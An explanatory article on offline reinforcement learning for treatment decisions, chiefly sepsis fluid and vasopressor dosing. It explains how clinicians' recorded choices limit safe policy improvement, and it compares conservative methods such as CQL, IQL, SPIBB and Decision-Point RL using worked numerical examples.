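# Offline reinforcement learning for medical treatment: how clinicians' behaviour limits safe improvement

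## Learning treatment from records of what clinicians did

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of decisions. Game-playing programs learn by trial and error over very many games, but no hospital can allow that with critically ill patients. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program instead learns from a fixed set of records of what clinicians decided and how their patients fared afterwards.

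*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists cancer and type 2 diabetes among the conditions researchers have studied, but sepsis in intensive care has become the usual test case. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Clinicians restore the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. When fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock, and more than 40% of such patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The traditional approach was to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brought no further improvement, and only then add a vasopressor.

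Clinicians still disagree about how much of each drug a particular patient needs, and when. Too much fluid seems to do harm, and so does leaving low blood pressure untreated. Treatment therefore varies widely between clinicians, and this variety makes their records worth learning from.

### A patient's course as a sequence of decisions

Much of the later work follows the set-up of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided each sepsis patient's record into four-hour windows, from 24 hours before the estimated onset to 48 hours after it, giving at most eighteen windows per patient. Each window holds 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory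 values and the drugs given. They averaged the heart rate readings within each window and added up the urine output. They replaced missing measurements with the last recorded value, but only for a limited time.

A four-hour time step is coarse for a patient whose blood pressure can change in minutes. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, defended it as a first compromise between what hospitals record and how fast patients change.

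The *state*, written s, is the patient's condition in one window, as far as the record shows it. The record never shows the whole condition, but the method assumes that what happens next depends on the present state and treatment, not on how the patient arrived there.

The *action*, a, is the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given during the window. Komorowski and colleagues sorted each into five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the non-zero doses. For vasopressors, the lowest non-zero level ends at 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the highest begins at 0.45. For fluids, the corresponding limits are 50 and 530 millilitres per four hours. Combining the five levels of each treatment gives 25 possible actions.

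The *reward*, r, is a number that measures how well things went. Here it is +100 at the end of the course if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if the patient had died, and zero in every window before that. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99 per window, so an outcome eighteen windows away still counts for about 83% of an immediate one.

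A *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each treatment a in each state s. The clinicians' combined policy is called the *behaviour policy*, although no single clinician follows it. If the records contain 100 windows in some state, and the patient got a little fluid and no vasopressor in 60 of them, the behaviour policy gives that treatment a probability of 0.6 in that state.

The *value function* measures how well patients can expect to do from a given state onwards under a given policy:

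V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π

Without discounting, a state from which 80% of patients survive has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The *Q-function*, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation, except that the first treatment is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π chooses the treatments from the next window onward. Suppose that V is 60 under the clinicians' policy and that Q for a moderate vasopressor dose is 70. If these numbers are right, giving that dose now and then returning to usual care would save five more patients in every hundred.

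To estimate Q for the clinicians, Komorowski and colleagues ran through the recorded courses over and over, 500,000 in all, and after each window adjusted the current estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is what the clinicians did in it, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A death first lowers the Q of the last treatment before it. Later passes also lower the Q of earlier treatments, so a death can affect the Q of a decision made weeks before, on the first day.

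### Copying clinicians or improving on them

The simplest way to use such records is to imitate them. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what a clinician would do in each state, and its prediction becomes the recommendation. Training ignores outcomes, so a treatment that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* contrasts this limitation with reinforcement learning, which may recommend something clearly different from what the clinician did. An imitation model may still avoid clinicians' occasional errors, since it follows the most common choice, but it has no information with which to rank a rare good treatment above a common mediocre one.

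Offline RL takes the same states and actions and adds the reward. Once the program has a Q-function, it can improve a policy by choosing in each state the treatment with the highest Q:

π(s) = the action a for which Q(s, a) is highest

The new policy has its own Q-function because the treatments in later windows have also changed. The program therefore recalculates the values and chooses treatments again, repeating both steps until no choice changes. This procedure, called policy iteration, can produce a course of treatment that no patient in the database received in full, by combining the first day of treatment from one group of patients with the second day from another.

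The program can improve on clinicians' decisions only by comparing the different treatments they gave to patients in the same state. For example, some patients got more vasopressor and some less, and one group did better. Where clinicians all chose the same treatment, the program has nothing to compare it with, because the alternatives lack support (enough recorded cases to learn from). The comparison is fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

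### Where the reward comes from

These methods need a reward r, and someone has to decide how to compute it. Most of the sepsis studies apply a fixed formula to the record, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. This approach is called *reward-model-free* because researchers don't train a separate model to predict the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, developers collect people's judgements of which of two results is better, train a reward model on those judgements, and then train a policy to produce results that the model scores highly.

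A "reward-model-free" method can still use a reward and a model of the patient. The term is easily confused with "model-free", which in reinforcement learning means that the program does not try to predict the next state. Yan and colleagues predict the next state by looking up the most similar cases in the database, then compute the reward from the predicted state by rule. Their general method can also estimate an unknown reward function from data, but the sepsis experiment did not require this. Komorowski and colleagues built their patient model by counting how often each treatment in each state led to each next state. In their 2019 reply, they report checking the model by simulating 2.5 million courses under the clinicians' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This close match is evidence that the model works for patients treated as clinicians usually treated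 them, but it is much weaker evidence about treatments that clinicians seldom gave.

Patients care about survival, but it is a sparse reward because the program receives only one number after as many as eighteen decisions. More recent work often uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score instead. European intensive care specialists drew up the score in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It gives each of six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, heart and circulation, nervous system, kidneys) 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient. Yan and colleagues set the reward in each four-hour window to 1 divided by the SOFA score, so the program gets a signal every four hours.

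Even a fixed rule can favour some improvements over others. Under 1/SOFA, lowering a patient's score from 4 to 2 raises the reward by 0.25, while lowering a much sicker patient's score from 20 to 18 raises it by less than 0.006. The rule therefore rewards a policy far more for improving patients who are already recovering, whether or not anyone intended this. The score itself also changes. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) introduced newer organ-support treatments and new thresholds.

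There is also a medical objection to frequent rewards. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because trials had shown that improving a short-term measure, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation, can accompany worse survival. They mention doctors who give repeated fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which may harm the organs later. The objection is weaker for SOFA because it is broader than any one of those measures, but it is still a stand-in for survival.

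Researchers can also adjust the reward function by hand. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) kept the reward for survival and subtracted 30 points whenever a decision met one of four descriptions of dangerous dosing. They chose 30 by trial and error. They point out that a policy's estimated value depends directly on the reward function, so a policy valued at 99 under one function does not necessarily treat patients better than a policy valued at 90 under another.

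Some researchers learn the reward from data instead of specifying it by hand. Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, inferred a reward for the anticoagulant heparin from the doses that clinicians chose, on the assumption that those choices reveal the clinicians' goals. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model grade discharge summaries of sepsis patients from 1 to 5, and trained a reward model to prefer the better-graded course of treatment. Both papers rightly object that fixed rules leave out too much. The usual rule for heparin uses a single clotting test, while clinicians also consider the patient's other illnesses and drugs. A rule based on survival scores a patient who leaves hospital well the same as one who leaves with lasting organ damage. But a learned reward is only an estimate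 of the goal, and its errors can be harder to spot than an error in a one-line formula.

### The AI Clinician

For their 2018 system, the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues reduced 48 variables to a manageable set of states by grouping similar windows into 750 clusters. They added two end states for death and discharge. With more than about 1,000 clusters, many would have been nearly empty. The policy is a table that assigns one of 25 treatments to each of the 750 clusters. They learned it by policy iteration from 80% of 17,083 admissions, excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times. They built 500 such models from different samples of the data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

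They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. Because of the discount, neither number converts directly into a survival rate. The learned policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. It would have given patients a vasopressor 30% of the time, compared with the 17% of the time they actually received one. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones, and was higher the further the doses were above or below them. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

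*Nature Medicine* published the result in October 2018, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the paper as highly influential in critical care and among designers of decision-support software. Imperial College London announced it under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* and said that the system had learnt from about 100,000 patients, but the training set held 13,666, and the great majority of the 100,000 were used only to test it. The original paper was more cautious. It called for prospective trials and listed several weaknesses, for instance that the second database recorded only deaths in hospital, not survival at 90 days, and that the program had some laboratory results earlier than doctors could have seen them. In the 2019 reply, the system's creators wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend drug doses directly to patients.

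The AI Clinician had not treated any patient in either database. The figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates from existing records how an unused policy would have performed, in this case by giving more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to treat them much as the policy would have. The policy therefore chose among treatments that clinicians at the Boston hospital had given, relied on those clinicians' records for evidence of what each treatment does, and was judged on patients treated by clinicians at the 128 other hospitals. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended a treatment that more than 5% of the patients in that state had received, and in the other 237 it recommended a rarer one. How far may a policy learned in this way depart from what clinicians did, and how would anyone know whether patients were better off as a result?

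## Why a policy cannot be trusted far from what clinicians tried

A small invented example shows where improvement over clinicians comes from. Every patient gets treatment A or B, then treatment C or D. After A, half the patients reach a good state and half a bad one, while after B 70% reach the good state. In the good state, C saves 80% of patients and D saves 90%. In the bad state, C saves 40% and D saves 30%.

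Clinicians choose A for 80% of patients and then choose C for 80% of patients in each state. So 54% of their patients reach the good state (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7), where 82% survive. The other 46% reach the bad state, where 38% survive. Overall survival is 0.54 × 82% + 0.46 × 38% = 61.8%.

The best policy gives B first, then D in the good state and C in the bad one. Its survival is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. Only 76 of the 1,000 patients received exactly this course, but the program can learn from many more. It can estimate survival with D in the good state from all 108 patients who got D there, including 80 who started with A, because it assumes that the first treatment affects survival only through the present state. A model that copied the clinicians' most common choices would give everyone A and then C, and survival would be 60%, slightly below the clinicians' own rate.

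The possible gain depends on which of the clinicians' decisions varied:

| What clinicians gave | Best policy from those treatments | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then C or D | B, then D in the good state and C in the bad | 75% |
| A or B, then always C | B, then C | 68% |
| Always A, then C or D | A, then D in the good state and C in the bad | 65% |
| Always A, then always C | A, then C | 60% |

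Improvement therefore depends on variation among clinicians. Had they always chosen A and C, a million more patients treated the same way would only make the 60% figure more precise. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) concede in their widely used tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that an algorithm may never discover good outcomes that the data do not contain. They set this problem aside by assuming that the data include such outcomes. A hospital's records may not meet that assumption, particularly where clinicians all follow the same protocol.

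### Extrapolation error

In a table of values, an untried treatment keeps its initial value. Many later systems replace the table with a neural network, which gives a value for any combination of state and treatment, including combinations that never occurred. The network estimates those values from the pattern of similar cases, and the estimates may be far off. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

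A wrong value would do little harm if nothing used it, but Q-learning, the most common method in medical applications, does use it. At each step it moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over all treatments a′

Here a′ is whichever treatment currently has the highest estimated value, even if no patient ever got it, instead of the treatment the patient got next. This procedure is a Bellman update, which calculates the value of one decision from the estimated value of the next.

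Suppose the two-step example includes another treatment, E, that nobody has tried in the good state. It would save 50% of patients there, but the network estimates 97%. The policy now prefers E to D because that estimate is too high. The next update carries the error back to the first decision, where the estimate for B rises to 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 40% = 79.9%. Under this policy, 47% of real patients would survive, far fewer than under the clinicians.

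A policy can favour overrated treatments even when the network's guesses are not too high on average. For example, ten untried treatments might each save 60% of patients, with the network's guess for each equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten guesses are too low is 1 in 1,024. The highest guess is therefore almost always 70%, and a policy that picks the treatment with the highest guess almost always picks one that the network overrates.

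When a program can experiment, such errors tend to correct themselves, because it tries the overrated action and gets a poor result. A program learning from a fixed set of records cannot test its estimates this way. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the consequences on a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two copies of a standard algorithm learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot and so generated the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, all the data came from a trained expert. The program soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn. Records from excellent clinicians would not by themselves prevent this, because they contain few examples of how badly the alternatives turn out.

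Something similar seems to happen with ventilators. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary deep Q-learning program on MIMIC-III records. One of its three settings was the pressure that the machine leaves in the lungs at the end of each breath. Physicians mostly kept it between 0 and 5 centimetres of water, but the program spread its choices over the whole range up to 15, including levels physicians rarely used. Kondrup and colleagues suspect that overestimated values caused these choices, but they did not prove it. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) supports their suspicion. In its tests, the same kind of program consistently overestimated values, most of all for unfamiliar patients.

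### Keeping the policy near the records

One remedy is to let the policy choose only among recorded treatments. The target stays the same, except that the maximum is taken only over treatments a′ that clinicians gave in state s′. This gives the *best supported policy*, which has 75% survival in the two-step example. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded starting state, provided that a given treatment in a given state always has the same result. Patients do not meet that condition. A patient may have survived by luck, so a single recorded case is weak evidence, and some methods require a minimum number of cases.

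When doses vary continuously, hardly any exact dose occurs twice, so "recorded" has to mean similar to a recorded treatment. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a network to generate treatments that resemble those in the records. It draws several candidates, adjusts each within a small range, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ is imitation if it draws one candidate and makes no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with very many candidates and a wide range. How well BCQ keeps the policy close to recorded treatments therefore depends on how accurately the network generates similar ones.

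Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves every treatment available but lowers the values of those that clinicians seldom chose. It looks for the Q-function that minimises

α { E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, a) ] } + ½ E[ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ]

The averages E are taken over the records, and the sum Σₐ covers all treatments in a state. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which fits Q to its target. The first term is close to the highest Q in each state, so minimising it lowers the estimate for whichever treatment currently looks best. The middle term has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises the estimates for treatments that clinicians gave. For a common treatment the two effects roughly cancel. Nothing raises the estimate for treatment E, so it falls from 97%. The weight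 α sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the step size α in the earlier formula.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the policy's average over its treatments, so the estimate for a single common treatment can still be too high. In Kondrup and colleagues' ventilator study, the CQL version mostly recommended end-of-breath pressures between 0 and 5, as physicians did. Its estimated value was 0.729, or 0.743 with an added reward for improving vital signs, compared with 0.502 for the physicians. An imitation model, which should score about the same as the physicians, scored 0.572. The physicians' value was calculated directly from their patients' recorded outcomes, while the others came from a fitted model, so some of the gap may be due to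 this difference in measurement.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating untried treatments during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a kind of average that counts values above it more heavily than values below it. A setting τ controls the imbalance. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among the recorded treatments. In the good state of the two-step example, where C saves 80% and D 90%, the mean under the clinicians' choices is 82%. The expectile, which is calculated without treatment E, is 86.9% for τ = 0.9 and 89.6% for τ = 0.99.

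IQL averages each treatment's results across patients before it gives more weight to the better treatments. If it took the expectile over individual patients' results instead, a treatment that rarely worked could look good because of a few lucky survivors. To obtain a policy, IQL copies the clinicians' choices, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)) so that choices with above-average results count for more. A small β gives almost plain imitation, and a large β comes close to always picking the treatment with the highest Q.

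IQL can give too little weight to a good treatment that clinicians rarely used. If they had given D to only 1% of patients in the good state, the expectile at τ = 0.9 would be 80.8%, and the earlier decision would hardly reflect that D is better than C. Raising τ helps, but makes the estimate depend more on a few patients.

Researchers are still working on the same trade-off. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) draws the policy towards recorded actions while favouring actions with high estimated value. It reports better results than several recent methods on standard simulated tasks.

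### Geo-IQL on sepsis records

IQL has no explicit measure of how unusual a recorded case is. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, added one and called the result Geo-IQL. The method treats each recorded combination of state and treatment as a point in space and calculates its average distance from its ten nearest neighbours. The 30% of points with the shortest average distances keep their full reward. The others lose some of it, with larger deductions for more isolated points. The program calculates the deductions once, before training, and then runs IQL as usual.

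Wanjari compared IQL and Geo-IQL on sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. IQL agreed with the clinician's choice 68.7% of the time and Geo-IQL 64.2%. On average, IQL's choices had a Q-value 0.017 lower than the clinicians' choices, while Geo-IQL's were 0.014 higher. In the last few decisions of a patient's stay, Geo-IQL agreed with clinicians more often than IQL did, 86.4% of the time against 75.0%. Wanjari concludes that IQL had ended up imitating clinicians, while Geo-IQL improved on them and stayed safe.

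These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Each method's gain is calculated from its own Q-function, and Geo-IQL's was trained on altered rewards, so the two gains are not on the same scale. A policy that wrongly chose treatment E in the two-step example would also show a gain by its own Q-function. The sepsis comparison left out CQL and an imitation model, the second of which would have shown how close IQL was to copying clinicians. High agreement at the end of a stay is also ambiguous because it includes patients who died, and matching the last treatments they received is not evidence of better care.

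The method also differs from its theory. Wanjari proves that subtracting a penalty that grows with a combination's distance from the data makes values pessimistic enough. The proof applies the penalty to untried combinations, but the program applies it only to recorded ones. The experiment does show that penalising isolated cases does not necessarily make a policy copy clinicians more closely, though it is unknown whether patients would benefit from the difference.

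### Familiar treatments, unfamiliar patients

The methods described so far mainly check whether clinicians gave a treatment to patients in a given state. A policy can pass that check at every step and still bring a patient to a state that is rare or absent in the records. Suppose that clinicians give a high dose of fluid in 10% of four-hour windows, and that a policy gives it in six windows in a row. If clinicians' choices in successive windows were independent, one patient in a million would have received that course, and the AI Clinician's records held far fewer than a million patients. Real choices are not independent, so such courses are less rare than that, but the number of matching patients still falls quickly as unusual choices accumulate. After a day, the patient may have an amount of fluid in their body that almost no one in the records had, and the program then has few cases from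 which to judge any next treatment.

This happens because data are limited and because networks handle somewhat different patients as if they were alike. It could not happen with unlimited records, since some patients would have followed every course that clinicians' choices allowed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the problem for CQL. Training uses only recorded states, so unfamiliar ones do no harm during training, but the finished policy may meet them in use.

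Mistakes can also build on each other. Levine and colleagues describe a model that copies ideal decisions and errs with probability ε when patients are in states like those in its data. Once a mistake puts a patient in an unfamiliar state, that error rate no longer applies, and the model may keep making mistakes for the rest of the treatment. Over H decisions, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with H²ε. It would grow only with Hε if the model could also train on the states its own decisions led to. With eighteen decision windows and an error rate of 1%, the worst case is about 3.2 mistakes per patient without this extra training and about 0.2 with it, leaving out a constant.

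Yan and colleagues make this their main argument against limiting only the treatments, and their guardian checks the state and the treatment together. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) had earlier lowered the values of both unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions, and reported better results on benchmark tasks than methods that considered only actions. BCQ partly addresses the problem by training two Q-networks and giving more weight to the lower estimate. The two estimates tend to differ for unfamiliar states, so this weighting steers the policy away from those states.

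### When pessimism brings back imitation

Every one of these safeguards has a price, and in CQL one can calculate it. Kumar and colleagues showed that their objective amounts to maximising the estimated return minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. In each state the penalty is proportional to

α Σₐ π(a | s) ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 )

where π_β is the behaviour policy. The sum is 0 for a policy that matches clinicians exactly. It is 4 for a policy that always gives a treatment which 20% of patients received, and 99 if only 1% received it.

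The choice between C and D in the good state can be treated as a separate decision, with survival measured in percentage points. Survival is 10 points higher with D than with C, and clinicians gave D to 20% of patients. With α = 1, the best policy under this penalty gives D to everyone. With α = 2, it gives D to 60% of patients, and with α = 8, to only 30%. At α = 8, survival in the good state is 83%, barely above the clinicians' 82%, although the records contain good evidence that giving D to everyone would raise it to 90%.

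The penalty also depends on the proportion of patients who received a treatment, not directly on the number. If 1% of 100,000 patients received a drug, there are 1,000 cases to learn from, yet the sum is still 99. With more data, a smaller α is enough to keep the estimates pessimistic, but developers have to choose the value. In a simulation, they can try several and see which produces the best policy. Kondrup and colleagues had to choose α using the records, and settled on 0.1 after considering values from 0.05 to 2.

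The danger is greatest where common practice is poor. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, a study of type 2 diabetes and sepsis, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) point out that time pressure, patients' preferences, inexperience and conflicting trials can all make a worse treatment the usual one. CQL may then mostly recommend it. They resample the records so that rare treatments appear more often in training, which weakens the penalty on them, and report substantially better estimated outcomes than with plain CQL. However, resampling adds no new patients. If ten people received a treatment, repeating their records a hundred times only makes the program rely more heavily on the same ten people.

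*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour in the data rose. Some of that decline is expected, because more random behaviour meant less expert behaviour to learn from.

CQL can sometimes improve on clinicians' choices, although Yan and colleagues argue that it can only imitate them. With a moderate α, it finds the better treatment in the two-step example, and Nambiar and colleagues estimated that even plain CQL would improve on standard care. Its tendency to imitate clinicians depends on how unevenly they chose among treatments and how heavily the developers weighted the penalty.

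*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in the records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Unconstrained learning produced a policy with a higher estimated value than imitating clinicians did, but its recommendations were far from what clinicians had done. A third policy, which departed from clinicians' usual choices only where there were enough similar cases, fell between the two. It disagreed with clinicians 71% less than the unconstrained policy did, and its estimated value was 1.28 units higher than imitation's, on a reward scale where recovery from a neurological injury earns 5.

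## Changing treatment only where clinicians have acted often enough

Conservative Q-learning can heavily penalise a treatment even if a thousand patients received it. A more direct safeguard is to count the patients who received each treatment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a method, SPIBB, that changes the behaviour policy (the "baseline") only for treatments with enough recorded cases and copies it everywhere else.

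### Counting cases before changing anything

SPIBB counts how often each treatment occurs in each state, and the developer sets a threshold, N. If a treatment has fewer than N cases in a state, SPIBB keeps its probability there exactly as it was under the clinicians. It adds up the probabilities of all the other treatments and assigns the total to whichever of them has the highest Q-value. Otherwise, SPIBB uses ordinary policy iteration.

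Suppose the records contain 95 decisions about one setting on a machine, all for patients in the same state. Clinicians left the setting unchanged 80 times, increased it 12 times and decreased it 3 times.

| Policy | Keep | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 84.2% | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| Threshold 5, if increasing has the higher Q | 0% | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Threshold 5, if keeping has the higher Q | 96.8% | 0% | 3.2% |
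| Threshold 15 | 84.2% | 12.6% | 3.2% |

At a threshold of 5, the policy may choose between keeping and increasing, and decreasing stays at 3.2% however good or bad it looks. At a threshold of 15, only keeping has enough cases, so no probability can move between actions and the policy is the same as the clinicians'.

The same rule limits how far a bad estimate can spread to earlier decisions. In place of the maximum over all treatments, SPIBB uses the target

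r + γ [ Σ π_β(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + p max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the rarely used treatments and the maximum over those used often enough, and p is the combined probability of the latter under the clinicians' policy. Suppose Q is 60 for keeping and 70 for increasing, and the estimate for decreasing has risen to 97 because three patients happened to do well. Ordinary Q-learning would pass 97 back to the previous decision. SPIBB with a threshold of 5 would pass back 0.032 × 97 + 0.968 × 70, or about 71.

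The rule also preserves bad treatments. If all three patients had died after a decrease, SPIBB would still decrease the setting for 3.2% of patients. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rare treatment but never raise it. The variant has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of their simulations. It lost this advantage when the data came from random choices, probably because rare actions tend to be worse than average only when the decision-maker is competent.

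### What the guarantee requires

SPIBB comes with a proof of safe policy improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the clinicians', where

ζ = [ 4V_max / (1 − γ) ] √( (2 / N) ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − G

V_max is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that a patient can accumulate. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and treatments, N is the threshold, and γ is the discount factor. G is the new policy's estimated gain over the clinicians, calculated with a patient model built from the counts. The guarantee is stronger when G is large and weaker when N is small. The 2^|S| appears because the proof has to allow for errors in the estimates of how often a treatment leads to any possible group of next states.

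For the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, with δ at 5%, the logarithm is about 533, of which 520 comes from 2^|S|. At a threshold of 5, the first part of ζ is then about 584,000 points. The best and worst possible policies are only 200 points apart, so subtracting an estimated gain of 30 points makes no practical difference.

Reducing the first part to 10 points, equivalent to five deaths per hundred patients, would require an N of about 17 billion. Even a margin of 200 points, which rules out no outcome, requires 43 million cases of every treatment that the policy is free to change. The AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions contained at most 307,000 four-hour windows, an average of 16 for each combination of state and treatment. N is so large partly because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 although no patient had more than 18 windows. Replacing 100 with 18 would still leave N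 above 500 million for the 10-point margin.

A worst-case guarantee can be much weaker than the results usually seen in practice. Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where a program had to find its way to a corner. The policy that generated the data scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scored 0.6. At a threshold of 10, the formula gives a margin of about 181, which is too large to be meaningful on that scale. Yet over 100,000 repetitions of the experiment, SPIBB's average score in the worst 1% of runs almost always matched or exceeded the original policy's score. Ordinary learning sometimes failed badly, even with large datasets, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared in the data only once or twice.

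How much SPIBB helps depends on how good the original policy is. On randomly generated problems with a poor original policy, SPIBB stayed too close to that policy when data were scarce, and ordinary learning did better. When the original policy was very good, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. SPIBB is therefore most useful where clinicians already treat patients well and an algorithm could easily make treatment worse.

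Researchers choose the threshold by trying several values, usually between 5 and 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 for its SPIBB comparisons because that seemed the best compromise. Its own method replaces the cut-off with a limit on the total change in each state, and changes to uncertain treatments count more towards that limit. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extended this method so that the policy should be no worse than clinicians on each of several objectives, and applied it to sepsis.

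The original proof also assumes that the behaviour policy is known, but nobody knows the clinicians' policy exactly. Three decreases in 95 decisions, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proved in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that the guarantee still holds with a policy estimated from the counts, but with a wider margin and less confidence. For the AI Clinician's 13,666 training admissions, their formula adds about 29,000 points to ζ. With a 5% allowance for each source of error, the overall confidence falls from 95% to 85%. In their simulations, using the estimated policy reduced performance only slightly.

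### Handing the decision back

SPIBB copies clinicians' probabilities but not their judgement, so it would decrease the setting for 3.2% of patients at random. The three patients whose setting clinicians decreased may have had something in common that a doctor could see but that was missing from the records.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) introduced Decision-Point RL in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. The method recommends a treatment only if at least N patients in that state received it and their average outcome was no worse than the average for all patients in the state. If no treatment meets both conditions, the method outputs DEFER and the clinician decides. Training therefore doesn't require estimating how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, but evaluating the finished policy still does.

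In the 95-decision example, the average value over all patients is about 62. At a threshold of 5, Decision-Point RL recommends increasing the setting, which has a value of 70. At a threshold of 15, only keeping the setting unchanged has enough cases, but its value of 60 is below average, so the method defers to clinicians. If keeping it unchanged had been better than average, the method would have recommended that for every patient, whereas SPIBB would still have given the two rare choices to 16% of patients. Decision-Point RL can therefore depart further from what clinicians do than SPIBB does at the same threshold.

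Decision-Point RL also makes better use of data from patients whose later course was unusual. After a common treatment, a hundred patients may end up in a hundred different conditions, each too rare to learn from separately. A method that lowers the value of every unfamiliar state will also lower the value of the treatment, even if nearly all of these patients survived. Decision-Point RL instead averages what happened to them and plans only between decisions that appear often enough in the data.

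Its guarantee is tighter as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with clinicians is at most

[ V_max / (1 − γ) ] √( (1 / N) ln( C / δ ) )

where C is the number of combinations of state and treatment with at least N cases, and total rewards run from 0 to V_max. The 2^|S| has gone. Even if all 18,750 combinations in the AI Clinician's table qualified, a margin of five deaths per hundred would take about 51 million cases of each. That is over 300 times fewer than SPIBB requires, and still far more than any intensive care database could supply. At usable thresholds, a treatment can also meet the second condition by luck, because its average only has to equal the clinicians' and need not exceed it by more than chance would explain.

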